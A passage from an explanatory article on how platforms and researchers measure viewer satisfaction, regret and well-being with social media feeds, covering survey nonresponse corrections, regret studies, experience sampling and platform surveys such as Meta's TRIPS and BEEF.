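With the teacher alone, answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 1.62 percent, dislikes by 2.27 percent and reports by 1.47 percent, while long-term retention rose by 0.01 percent. Adding the response weights cut "inappropriate" answers by a further 1.95 percent and sexual-content complaints by 2 percent. In the months after launch, "inappropriate" answers were down 2.06 percent, reports 1.75 percent and dislikes 2.57 percent. The falls in dislikes and reports are useful evidence because they don't depend on who answers surveys,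 though only some unhappy viewers use those buttons.

### Separating opinions from the habit of responding

Some people respond to almost everything, whether with a like, a dislike or a survey answer. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer et al., 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that tries to keep this habit from affecting the ranking. For each person and video, the model estimates three hidden quantities: how much the person will consume, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether their reaction will be positive or negative. The likelihood of responding helps the model interpret feedback during training, but YouTube leaves it out of the ranking score because a response could just as well be a dislike.

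The model also ignores missing feedback during training instead of counting it as negative. In a live test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67 percent. That gain reflects the whole design, which also corrects for differences in video length. Like other methods, this one learns only from the feedback people gave, so it will still overestimate satisfaction if satisfied people answer surveys more often than dissatisfied people with the same recorded characteristics.

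Meta weights the answers to its Reels survey to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias, and says the resulting data accurately reflect real preferences. This claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's acknowledgment that survey bias is still an unsolved problem. Weights like these can correct only for characteristics that Meta has recorded.

### Randomized inducements to respond

Bailey, a political scientist, describes a way to handle the uniform group by randomly changing people's chance of responding without changing their opinions. For example, in a 2022 Wisconsin poll, pollsters for the New York Times and Siena offered a randomly chosen group $30 to respond. Statisticians call such a change a randomized response instrument.

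Suppose the platform offers a reward for answering to a random half of the uniform group. Of the 5,000 people not offered it, 75 satisfied and 25 dissatisfied people answer. Of the 5,000 offered it, 1,250 satisfied and 616 dissatisfied people answer, so the share of respondents who are satisfied falls from 75 to 67 percent. Because the split is random, the two halves are equally satisfied overall, and the shares would have matched if replying had nothing to do with satisfaction.

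The platform can then estimate the true level of satisfaction by trying different values. For each one, it calculates how much the reward must have multiplied the odds of replying (the chance of replying divided by the chance of not replying).

| Assumed true satisfaction | Effect on satisfied people's odds | Effect on dissatisfied people's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | ×43 | ×31 |
| 50% | ×32 | ×32 |
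| 60% | ×28 | ×35 |

Bailey's method assumes that the reward affects both kinds of people equally, which is true only at 50 percent. His own calculation reaches the same result differently, by searching for weights that make satisfaction uncorrelated with the random offer, as it must be in the full population.

The assumption would fail if, for example, the reward appealed mainly to dissatisfied people. That would also change the mix of answers and make the method's correction wrong. Bailey warns that the result could then be worse than with ordinary weighting. The reward must also not affect how people answer, but someone who has just received a gift from an app may feel more favorable toward its videos.

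Feeds pose a further difficulty because so few people respond to surveys there. The reward in the example raised the response rate from 2 to 37 percent. A reward that only doubled everyone's odds of replying would lower the share of satisfied respondents from 75 to about 74.6 percent, and a platform would need well over 100,000 answers to detect that change reliably.

Bailey tested the method on a 2019 survey of 3,573 American adults from a standing panel. Half got political questions in the usual way, and 61 percent of them answered. To discourage responses, the survey let the other half choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and 22 percent of them chose politics and answered. In the raw data, 77 percent of respondents said they were "absolutely certain" to vote. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75 percent, while Bailey's method lowered it to about 57 percent, which is closer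 to usual turnout in midterm elections.

The method made little difference to the national estimate of President Trump's approval, but it raised the estimate among white Midwesterners from 43 percent under ordinary weighting to 58 percent. Among white Republicans, it lowered the estimated share who strongly approved from about 49 to 34 percent. A platform could similarly find no bias in its average survey score but have large biases for political posts or new users. No true approval figure exists to check these estimates against, and Bailey recommends reporting both kinds of estimate along with their assumptions.

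### Doubly robust estimates and following up

Bailey combines the random instrument with a doubly robust estimate, which uses both a model of who replies and a model of what people would answer. It starts with a predicted answer ŝ for everyone and adds a correction based on the real answers:

Estimated satisfaction = average of ŝ + (1/N) × the sum of (s − ŝ)/π over all answers

In the example with two groups, a poor model might predict 70 percent satisfaction for everyone, which is 10 points too low for the people who often reply and 30 points too high for those who seldom do. Weighted by the inverse response rates, these errors average 10 points too high, and subtracting that average lowers the estimate to the correct 60 percent. If the predictions were right and the response rates wrong, the errors would average zero and the estimate would again be correct, so the method works if either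 the model of satisfaction or the model of response is right.

In the uniform group, ordinary versions of both models are wrong. The prediction is 75 percent for everyone and the answers also average 75 percent, so there is no error to correct. A doubly robust estimate can handle this case only with extra information, such as that from a random instrument.

Another way to get that information is to ask nonrespondents again. Bailey cites a proposal by Coppock and colleagues to choose some of them at random and do whatever it takes to get their answers. In the uniform group, 9,800 people ignored the survey, and 49.5 percent of them were satisfied. If the platform picked 200 of them at random and all 200 answered, it could estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points. Combining their answers with the original ones would give an estimate of overall satisfaction close to the true 50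 percent.

The main difficulty is getting everyone to answer. Bailey notes that it is hard to reach a 40 percent response rate even in academic surveys that last months, and a partial follow-up can be selective in the same way as the first survey. A partial follow-up could still serve as a random instrument, under the same assumptions. On a feed, a delayed follow-up would also mix ratings from memory with ratings given right after watching. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the academics behind POPROX, a news recommender built for research, were considering whether to offer incentives for completing surveys.

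### Tests that change who replies

An A/B test starts with two similar groups of users, but the new version can change who answers the survey, so the respondents in the two groups may differ.

In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated a test in which the new version had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9 to 15 percent. Because the extra responses came disproportionately from satisfied people, comparing the two versions' answers showed a false 7-point improvement.

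The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times, with 10,000 users in each run, and tried several corrections. The first column of figures below shows the average false improvement in percentage points, and the second shows the typical size of the error in a single test.

| Method | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw answers | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 |
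| Predicting everyone's answer | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Doubly robust estimate | −0.2 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Predicting everyone's answer was almost unbiased on average, but it was typically off by about 6 points in a single test, and a company runs a test only once. Adversarial balancing, which looks for weights that make respondents hard to tell apart from the full group, had more bias but much smaller errors. These results come from favorable conditions, where the researchers recorded every characteristic that affected both satisfaction and replying. Most methods got worse when the researchers recorded only distorted versions of those characteristics.

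Companies can more reliably estimate how the new version affected the people who received it and replied. Several methods cut the bias in this narrower estimate to less than 1 point, with typical errors of about 2 points. This estimate doesn't cover people who didn't reply. All of these corrections assume that recorded characteristics explain any link between satisfaction and replying, so none of them would work for the uniform group.

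Small shifts in who replies could account for some of the gains that platforms report. Li and colleagues found a 0.93 percent rise in "Satisfied" answers. With 71 percent of answers favorable at the start, the same rise would appear with no change in satisfaction if satisfied people's response rate went from 2.00 to 2.07 percent and other people's stayed the same. A platform can check for such a shift by comparing response rates between users who see the new version and users who see the old one. Equal rates make a shift less likely but don't rule it out, because the new version could have gained some satisfied respondents and lost as many dissatisfied ones.

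## Regret as a measure of unwanted use

Weighting can make survey answers more representative, but it can't add a comparison that the question left out. Someone may sincerely rate every video they watched in an evening as satisfying and still think at midnight that they should have gone to bed. That is regret, the judgment that one should have chosen differently. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes regret as requiring that people had a part in what happened and realize or imagine that a different decision would have been better. A regret question requires respondents to make this comparison, which a "worth your time" question only invites.

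### Kinds of regret

Gilovich and Medvec, whose work Zeelenberg and Pieters review, found that people regret actions more in the short term and inactions more in the long term. A survey on the evening of a session will therefore mostly pick up regret about not stopping sooner. It will miss the regret of someone who realizes at fifty that they never learned the guitar because they spent the time scrolling.

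What people regret also depends on what they think the situation called for. In one experiment in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002), participants judged how much a soccer coach would regret a defeat. If the team had been winning before, they expected a coach who had changed the lineup to feel more regret than one who had left it alone, and the reverse if the team had been losing. By the same logic, someone who has already lost a week of evenings to an app may mainly regret not deleting it.

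A second distinction is between regret about how one decided and regret about the result. Zeelenberg and Pieters give the example of someone who drives home slightly drunk, arrives safely and regrets it the next morning. A student who stops writing an essay to open TikTok and finds an excellent lecture may regret the decision but not the result. Someone who sets aside half an hour for a promising documentary and finds it dull may regret only the result. Better ranking could have helped the documentary viewer, but showing the student an even better lecture wouldn't have made it any wiser to stop writing.

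### Regret, dissatisfaction and low mood

Regret, dissatisfaction with content and low mood are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. Someone who watches two hours of excellent comedy may go to bed cheerful and satisfied with every video, yet sure that they should have slept instead. Someone on a delayed train may find their feed mediocre but not regret using it, because they had nothing better to do, and they may be cheerful about an upcoming holiday. Someone who reads a friend's post about a death in the family may be sad but glad to have read it.

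Regret and disappointment lead people to act differently. Zeelenberg and Pieters studied customers who were unhappy with a service and found that regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. If feeds are similar, the people with the most regret may leave the platform without ever pressing "see less".

### A week of screenshots

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) followed 17 American adults with Android phones for a week. A study app sampled their phone use. Whenever they opened an app during a sampled period, the study app asked why they had opened it, with answers such as "communicate or interact with others", "browse social media" and "no specific goal". It then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants looked through the screenshots of each session and rated their agreement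 with "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7.

The researchers asked about regret in the evening, partly because people need time to compare a session with what else they could have done. Participants had more distance by then than they would when answering a survey card at the end of a video, and the screenshots reminded them of what they had seen. Participants had also told the app their immediate purpose when they opened it. The regret question didn't mention their wider aims, but it is hard to judge regret without considering those aims.

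Participants rated 3,946 sessions in all kinds of apps. The researchers analyzed 664 of these more closely, covering Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit and containing 34,313 screenshots. They excluded X because its recommended and followed feeds often look identical. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, describe each screenshot and then sort it into one of seven activities, using the previous few descriptions as context. On a test set, 79 percent of its labels matched those two human raters had settled on after discussing their differences. Before that discussion, the raters had agreed on 88 percent.

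People regretted sessions most when they had opened an app with no specific goal. They regretted sessions less when they had opened the app to browse social media, less again for entertainment and information, still less for communication, and least for productive tasks. One participant said she was less likely to regret going on Facebook when she was taking a deliberate break than when she was putting off something else.

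Regret also varied with what people looked at. The researchers first labeled each social media session by its most common activity. People most regretted sessions of mostly comments or recommended posts, followed by sessions of mostly posts from followed accounts. They regretted messaging and searching less. The researchers then predicted regret from each activity's share of the session, the session's length, the app and the person's reason for opening it. The shares of recommended posts, comments and posts from followed accounts each still helped predict regret. Instagram sessions tended to begin with messages and followed accounts and shift toward recommended posts after about a minute, whereas TikTok sessions consisted mostly of recommended posts from the start.

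People who opened an app to message someone often ended up browsing. Of 136 such sessions, 90 included some activity other than messaging, and over 60 percent of the screenshots showed something else. Average regret was only slightly higher in sessions with other activity (3.02) than in those without (2.87), and both were below the 3.95 average when people had set out to browse. Perhaps people had sent their message and felt the visit had served its purpose.

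The count of detours is probably too high, because one screenshot labeled as a different activity was enough to make a session a detour. In the test set, the model recognized 15 of 16 messaging screenshots. If its errors were independent, it would mislabel at least one screenshot in almost half of all ten-screenshot sessions that contained only messages. Such errors would also obscure the difference in regret between the two groups.

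Because each of the 17 volunteers rated many sessions, the study can show that the same people regret some kinds of use more than others, but not how common regret is among social media users. Twelve of the volunteers were women, ten had professional or doctoral degrees, and all were willing to let an app take screenshots in exchange for $200. They could delete sessions they wanted to keep private, and may have deleted some they regretted. Being asked "why are you here" so often could also have changed what they did.

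The study also doesn't show that recommended posts cause regret. People who are avoiding work may scroll through recommendations and regret the session, but they might have regretted it just as much with a different feed. To settle this, a platform would have to randomly vary the share of recommended posts people see and compare their regret.

### Earlier and later studies

The screenshot study built on two earlier ones. In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (Lukoff, Yu and colleagues, 2018), 45 American adults let an app log their phone use for two weeks and answered questions about a sample of it. On a seven-point scale of meaningfulness, they rated habitual use 0.68 points below use with a purpose, and browsing social media 0.67 points below productive tasks. The share of people who said they had a specific goal fell from 66 percent when they opened an app to 51 percent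 partway through.

Lukoff and colleagues read this drop as people losing their purpose during use. But they never asked about the same session twice, so some of the drop may come from comparing different sessions. They could ask partway through only if a session lasted at least 15 seconds, and many quick, purposeful checks would have ended by then.

Finding phone use meaningless is also different from regretting it. One participant, who worked in customer service, used his phone to calm down after customers swore at him. What he looked at may have meant little to him, but he was glad of the escape.

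Cho and colleagues (2021) studied regret over individual features rather than whole apps. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the results, people regretted using passive features, such as scrolling a feed, more than active ones, such as searching and messaging. They also regretted getting sidetracked by recommendations. The screenshot study supports the first finding more strongly than the second, because the detours it measured added little regret.

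Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected regret ratings for 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, mostly undergraduates at one university. Regret correlated weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with how far people felt they had overrun their intended time (0.48). It was also higher between midnight and 10 a.m., even after adjusting for those sessions being longer. However, people reported the overrun after the session, in the same survey as their regret, so regret may have led them to underestimate how long they had meant to stay. The screenshot study avoided this problem by asking about intentions first.

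A larger survey isn't always more useful for studying regret, because it may measure something else. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classified 27 percent as very likely addicted, but a person can regret an evening on TikTok without being addicted.

### Mozilla's regretted videos

The largest collection of regrets is about individual videos. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching, and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

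Mozilla's best-known result was that 71 percent of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. The journalist Casey Newton objected that recommendations account for most watch time anyway (Tubefilter, 2021). Mozilla cites YouTube's figure of 70 percent of views, so the 71 percent alone is almost no evidence that recommended videos are more likely to be reported. A better comparison is based on what the volunteers themselves watched. They were 40 percent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

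The reports are also a doubtful measure of regret. Mozilla deliberately left the word undefined, and volunteers had joined a campaign about harmful recommendations. Among the reported videos that reviewers thought broke YouTube's rules, misinformation was the largest category. Someone who reports a false video about COVID-19 may be angry at YouTube without blaming themselves. Reporting takes effort, as pressing a "see less" button does. The rate of 11 reports per 10,000 videos in English-speaking countries is therefore weak evidence of how many videos people wish they hadn't watched.

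### Dividing a session's regret among posts

Regret in the two phone studies applies to a whole session, but a ranking system scores individual posts. To rank by regret, a platform would have to estimate how much each post contributed to the regret about a session.

Suppose Dana watches her three videos in one evening and rates her regret at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The simplest way to assign that regret to individual videos is to split the 5 points in proportion to viewing time. Another is to compare the evening with similar ones that lacked one of the videos. If her regret was 1 without the street fight, 4 without the documentary and still 5 without the puppy, this method assigns 4 points to the fight, 1 to the documentary and none to the puppy.

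| Video | Minutes watched | Blame by time | Blame by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Puppy | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Documentary | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Both methods rank the puppy first. Dividing by time ranks the documentary last because it is long, while the comparison ranks the fight last. A platform that used the time method would favor short clips whether or not people regretted them. The first analysis in the screenshot study labels a session by its most common activity. This resembles an extreme version of the time method, in which the documentary would get all 5 points.

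The comparison comes closer to measuring what a platform needs to know, which is how much regret it would prevent by leaving a video out. But the evenings compared must be otherwise alike, and Dana may have had an exam after one of them. A platform could address this by withholding kinds of posts at random, but it would need many session ratings, and people rarely answer even one-tap surveys. The method can also count the same regret twice. If removing either the fight or the documentary alone would have gotten Dana to bed on time, each would be assigned all 5 points.

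Sometimes people regret a session without any particular post being the cause. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a visit is worth less when the alternative is worth more, and at one in the morning the alternative is sleep. Reordering Dana's videos does little to change that. A system designed only to minimize regret would also do best by driving her away, since she can't regret a session she never had. A platform would have to weigh predicted regret against the value of a visit, and sometimes suggest stopping.

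Predicting regret before a session is hard too. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on phone and smartwatch data to distinguish sessions a person regretted more than usual from the rest. Given one session of each kind, the combined model ranked them correctly 74 percent of the time for people whose other sessions it had trained on, and about 56 percent of the time for new people, where guessing would give 50. The 74 percent may overstate how well the model would predict future sessions, because the researchers split each person's sessions at random between training and testing. The model could therefore train on some sessions and be tested on others from the same day. Its most useful input, the previous day's screen time, is identical for all sessions on a given day, so it could have helped the model identify days with more regret.

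### Regret and guilt about screen time

People may report regret because they have learned to feel guilty about using their phones. *MyTime* (Hiniker, Hong and colleagues, 2016) describes a culture in which people mock both "distracted addicts" and "out-of-touch luddites", so people worry about using their phones both too much and too little. A feed that reduced regret might therefore only steer people toward whatever currently seems respectable.

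General guilt about screen time does not explain the ratings. It would lead people to regret most of their sessions about equally, or to regret the long ones most, and they did neither. Only about 20 percent of the variation in regret that Ahmed and colleagues measured came from stable differences between people, though some of the remaining 80 percent must be noise. Regret depended much less on how long a session lasted than on whether it ran longer than the person intended.

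It is harder to rule out a narrower kind of guilt, in which people may have learned that messaging is wholesome and scrolling is shameful. That would produce much the same pattern as the screenshot study found. One finding against this explanation is that participants regretted sessions opened for entertainment about as much as those opened for information, although information sounds more respectable. But one would expect the previous day's screen time to predict guilt. It could also predict well-founded regret, if a heavy day leaves more undone.

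A survey answer influenced by guilt can still be useful. Someone may feel guilty about scrolling through dinner because they believe, on reflection, that they owe their family attention. To distinguish such a belief from a vague sense of having done wrong, a survey could ask what the person would rather have done, as Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) did in a questionnaire about regretted smartphone use. An answer like "I wanted to call my sister" names a choice the person could have made, while "Anything but my phone" may be guilt, so a platform should be slower to rerank a feed because of it.

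## Experience sampling and surveys about longer periods of use

Questions about regret may prompt guilt, because people know they are being asked whether they should have been on their phones. Researchers can instead ask how people feel at various points in the day, then compare moments soon after social media use with other moments, so nobody has to judge whether a session was worthwhile. Platforms and outside researchers also survey people about their experiences over a session, a week or a month. Both kinds of question can pick up effects of a whole feed that a survey question about one video would miss, but the answers don't show which posts were responsible.

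### How experience sampling works

Researchers call the first approach experience sampling. Participants get a message on their phones several times a day, usually at random, so that their answers cover dull moments as well as memorable ones. Each survey closes after a set time, often between 40 and 90 minutes, which keeps people from filling in the morning's survey from memory at bedtime. After a week or two, each person has given dozens of answers, and researchers can compare one person's answers at different times as well as compare people with one another.

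The two comparisons can give opposite results. Here are four invented answers from two people:

| | Minutes of scrolling in the past hour | Mood (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Omar, Tuesday | 10 | 5 |
| Omar, Wednesday | 20 | 4 |
| Ruth, Tuesday | 40 | 8 |
| Ruth, Wednesday | 50 | 7 |

Both were a point less happy on the day they scrolled for ten minutes longer. But Ruth, who is retired and has more free time, scrolls 30 minutes more than Omar on average, and her mood is three points higher. So each person's mood is one point lower with ten extra minutes of scrolling, even though comparing Ruth's averages with Omar's gives a mood one point higher for every ten extra minutes. A single line fitted to all four answers would rise by 0.8 points for every ten minutes, which might lead someone to conclude that scrolling cheers people up.

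To avoid this mistake, researchers split each person's use into an average and a difference from that average:

Moodₜ = a + b × (average use) + w × (useₜ − average use) + c × moodₜ₋₁ + error

Here b is the between-person effect and w is the within-person effect. Ruth's average is 45 minutes, so when she scrolls for 50, her difference is 5. If we leave out moodₜ₋₁, the person's mood at the previous prompt, b is 0.1 per minute in the example and w is −0.1. If we include it, w estimates how mood has changed since that prompt. Many models also let w vary from person to person.

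"Effect" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean that scrolling caused the change. Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations based on traits or circumstances that stay the same for each person, such as being retired. But Omar may scroll longer on evenings when he is already tired, and the within-person effect would include the influence of that tiredness.

### A week with Twitter users

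*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) reports a 2021 study that sent American Twitter users five surveys a day for seven days. Each survey arrived by text message at a random time between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., and participants had 40 minutes to answer. The first question was whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes. Participants who had used it reported what they did there and why, and the rest answered filler questions of the same length, so nobody could shorten the survey by saying no. Everyone then rated their emotions, their sense of belonging to a community, and how warmly they felt toward Democrats and Republicans.

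The 252 people in the analysis answered about 25 of the 35 surveys on average, for a total of 6,218 responses. They had just used Twitter when they gave roughly a quarter of these responses. The table shows, in standard deviations, how their answers at those times differed from their own usual level.

| What participants reported | Difference with Twitter use |
|---|---|
| Boredom | +0.22 |
| Outrage (anger, disgust and repulsion) | +0.19 |
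| Sense of belonging | +0.11 |
| Polarization (gap in warmth between the parties) | +0.03 |
| Well-being (positive minus negative emotions) | −0.10 |

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If well-being follows a bell curve, a moment with Twitter use would be worse than a comparable moment without it about 53 times in 100. By comparison, the researchers estimated that well-being was 0.15 standard deviations higher after an in-person social interaction, but that estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) found that young adults in Spain felt better after talking face to face than after digital contact, while a small Dutch sample showed no such difference. In both countries, people felt better after interactions they rated as higher in quality.

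The results depended on what people did on Twitter and why they used it. Scrolling down the feed was associated with 0.08 lower well-being. Replying to tweets was associated with 0.23 more belonging, and looking at trending topics or other people's profiles with 0.15 more each. People who had been looking for information reported 0.14 more outrage, and those who had wanted entertainment were very slightly more polarized (0.04). Well-being was lowest (0.25 lower) when people had used Twitter to distract themselves from stressful events. That result is hard to attribute to Twitter, because these people were already dealing with something stressful.

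Some associations appeared only in comparisons between people. Frequent Twitter users were lonelier than others, but people didn't become clearly lonelier when they used it, so lonely people may use Twitter more. People who often retweeted were also more polarized. Well-being fell on average with use, but many participants felt better when they had used Twitter. Personality, age and gender didn't explain why participants differed.

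Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked participants about their emotions and their Twitter use over the same 30 minutes, but describe the results as changes over the half hour after Twitter use. Someone who got a rude email at 3:00 and opened Twitter at 3:10 would give the same answers as someone whom Twitter had upset. Adjusting for mood at the previous survey doesn't solve this, since that survey was at least two hours earlier. The order of the questions may also have affected the emotion ratings. Just before giving them, people who had used Twitter had been thinking about their reasons for using it, which might have included a stressful event.

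The researchers preregistered the study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They then dropped those hypotheses to explore the data more broadly, and they say the study no longer counts as preregistered. With eight activities, five reasons for use and several outcomes, some associations were likely to appear by chance. The overall drop in well-being is therefore more believable than any particular finding about replying or trending topics, though even that drop could partly reflect people opening Twitter when they feel bad.

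### Averages and individuals

Studies of adolescents have reached conflicting results about the average effect of social media on well-being. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 about their social media use and how happy they felt, six times a day for a week. On average, they were no more or less happy when they had used social media in the past hour. But after passive use, such as looking at other people's posts, 46 percent felt better, 44 percent felt no different and 10 percent felt worse.

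These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers counted a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 as no difference, and each adolescent had given only about 34 answers. If each person's correlation were calculated separately from 34 answers, more than half of people with no real association would fall outside that range by chance. The researchers found statistical evidence of real differences between adolescents, but they can't reliably assign a given adolescent to a group from these data.

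A much longer study by some of the same researchers had a more negative result. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) asked 479 Dutch adolescents every evening for 100 days how happy they had felt and how long they had used their three main platforms. They told the adolescents to check their phones' screen-time records. Happiness was slightly lower on days with more use (−0.08), and the association was negative for 64 percent of the adolescents and positive for 11 percent.

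The results differ from those of the 2020 study partly because the cutoffs differ. The later study counted any association beyond −0.05 as negative. The 2020 study's cutoff was −0.10, which would have put an adolescent with the average association of −0.08 in the "no difference" group. An association of that size also accounts for less than 1 percent of the day-to-day variation in happiness. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents. This goes beyond their evidence, because something else may affect both social media use and happiness. For example, a day at home with a cold may bring both more scrolling and less happiness.

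The differences between platforms are more informative, since a day at home should increase the use of most apps. More time on TikTok (−0.09), YouTube (−0.08) and Instagram (−0.05) went with less happiness, while more time on Snapchat went with slightly more (0.03) and time on WhatsApp was unrelated to happiness. Adolescents also felt closer to their friends on days when they used WhatsApp (0.17) or Snapchat (0.09) more. The apps with negative results are the ones built mainly around recommended posts, but people also use the apps for different purposes and perhaps on different kinds of days. For instance, seeing friends may lead to both more messages and more happiness.

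In *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, Vaid, Kroencke and colleagues (2024) studied who responds badly to social media and where, using 120,599 reports from 1,632 students at the University of Texas at Austin. On average, students felt slightly worse after using social media, with differences of 0.02 to 0.08. Students who were depressed or dissatisfied with life tended to feel worse after using it than others did. Well-being was also lower when students used social media around close friends or outdoors than when they used it at home or alone.

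The findings about average associations are better supported than those about kinds of people and places. The researchers derived 26 hypotheses from students surveyed in fall 2020 and tested them on a second group in spring 2021. Four of the five hypotheses about averages held up, but only six of the 21 about kinds of people and places did. The researchers suspect that the pandemic was partly responsible, because the first group was in lockdown and the second was back on campus. The findings about depression and place come from a later analysis that combined the two groups. A platform that used such findings to predict who would feel worse after a session would be relying on patterns that mostly failed to repeat within a year at one university.

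### Whether mood or use comes first

Several recent studies compared answers from one prompt to the next to find out whether social media use comes before a low mood or after it. In *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 154 Canadian adolescents, mostly 13 or 14 years old, four times a day for two weeks. When the adolescents had browsed social media, they reported somewhat stronger negative emotions at the next prompt, usually about three hours later (0.11). Posting didn't predict stronger negative emotions, and stronger negative emotions didn't predict more browsing or posting at the next prompt.

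This order suggests that browsing affects mood. But in the researchers' models, browsing had no clear link with negative emotions reported for the same period, when one would expect the feed's effect to be strongest. Colasante and colleagues suggest that browsing may cause trouble later by using up time, as when an adolescent falls behind on homework and starts to worry. If so, the problem would be the length of the visit, and showing different posts might not help. The researchers describe the overall evidence in their study as weak.

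Asking about specific experiences gives a clearer picture than asking about use. In *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect*, Sequeira, McKone and colleagues (2025) asked 94 American adolescents aged 12 to 15 which experiences from a list they had had on social media since the last prompt. Some were threatening, such as being bullied, blocked or drawn into an argument, and others were rewarding, such as receiving encouragement. Over 15 days, 41 percent reported no threatening experiences. Participants were in a worse mood than usual when they reported a threatening experience and a better mood than usual when they reported a rewarding one. By the next prompt, a threatening experience no longer predicted any change in mood.

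The adolescents may have recovered within a few hours, or the study may have been too small to detect any remaining effect. Adolescents in a bad mood may also have been quicker to interpret a comment as mean. This last problem is worse when the question about social media is itself about feelings. In *Momentary Associations Between Emotional Responses to Social Media and Affect*, Boyd, Dreier and colleagues (2024) asked 62 adolescents three times a day for eight weeks how their latest social media use had made them feel and how they felt now. When participants felt worse than usual about their latest use, they also felt worse in general, but the two questions may measure nearly the same thing. Sequeira and colleagues asked about concrete events partly for this reason.

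They also found, as the Canadian study had, that earlier mood didn't predict later use. This doesn't settle whether people turn to social media when they feel bad. *Rethinking social media metrics*, a study of university students, describes the evidence on that question as inconsistent. Someone who opens an app to take their mind off a bad phone call does so within minutes, and surveys several hours apart would mostly miss it. To separate the effect of the feed from the reason for opening it, researchers need to randomly assign changes to the feed. Platforms can do that, and they usually measure the results with surveys about longer periods.

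### Surveys about a session, a week or a month

In 2023 YouTube ran a user-level survey that asked people which problems they had noticed on their homepage that day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the options included too many clickbait videos, too many videos with spoilers and too few videos from new topics or channels. A question about a single video can't reveal a shortage of new topics or channels, since people can't rate a video that never appeared. It would also miss repetition, since someone may enjoy each of ten chess videos and still think ten is too many.

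Some platforms ask about the previous session when a person next opens the app. People then have more distance from the session than when they answer a survey card in the feed, and they know whether they slept badly or finished their work, but they have to answer from memory.

Meta has run a survey on Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS (tracking reach of integrity problems survey), which measures the share of users who say they encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. In 2021 Instagram ran another survey, based on its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). TRIPS focused on experiences that broke Meta's rules, while BEEF also covered other bad experiences, according to Meta's slides in an appendix published by the Molly Rose Foundation (2024), a British suicide-prevention charity.

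The distinction matters because much of what upsets people is allowed. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned part-time, described an example in an internal note that became public as Bejar (2023). His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars on Instagram, and someone told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking the rules. Béjar wrote that 51 percent of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1 percent of those reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2 percent of the reported cases. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have had a bad experience, 5,100 would have reported it, and about 100 would have seen the content removed. A platform that relied on reports would therefore miss almost all the bad experiences found by the survey.

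The percentages from such surveys need careful reading, though. In notes on the documents he gave to the US Senate, Bejar (2023) explains that only people who said they had had a bad experience went on to the second part of the BEEF survey, and that the breakdown by age doesn't adjust for this. If half of all users continued and 20 percent of them reported a particular problem, only 10 percent of all users would have reported it. The same question of who was counted arises for other figures, such as the 19 percent of young teenagers who reported unwanted nude images in a 2021 Instagram survey, covered in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". They do depend on memory and on what people count as harmful, but this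 kind of harm depends partly on how people experience something, so the company can't measure it without asking them.

Outsiders can run such surveys too. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has surveyed a panel of American adults since early 2023, starting with 1,965 people (Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) reports the first results). For each service they use, people say whether in the past 28 days they have

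- experienced something that affected them negatively,
- seen content they consider bad for the world,
- experienced a meaningful connection with others, or
- learned something useful or important.

In the first survey, 31 percent of Twitter users had seen content they considered bad for the world, compared with 2 percent of LinkedIn users. Almost two years and five surveys later, the figure for X was 33 percent, a change within the margin of error. Some other answers changed much more. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* that the share of Reddit users who had learned something useful rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share of WhatsApp users who had felt a meaningful connection rose by almost 12.

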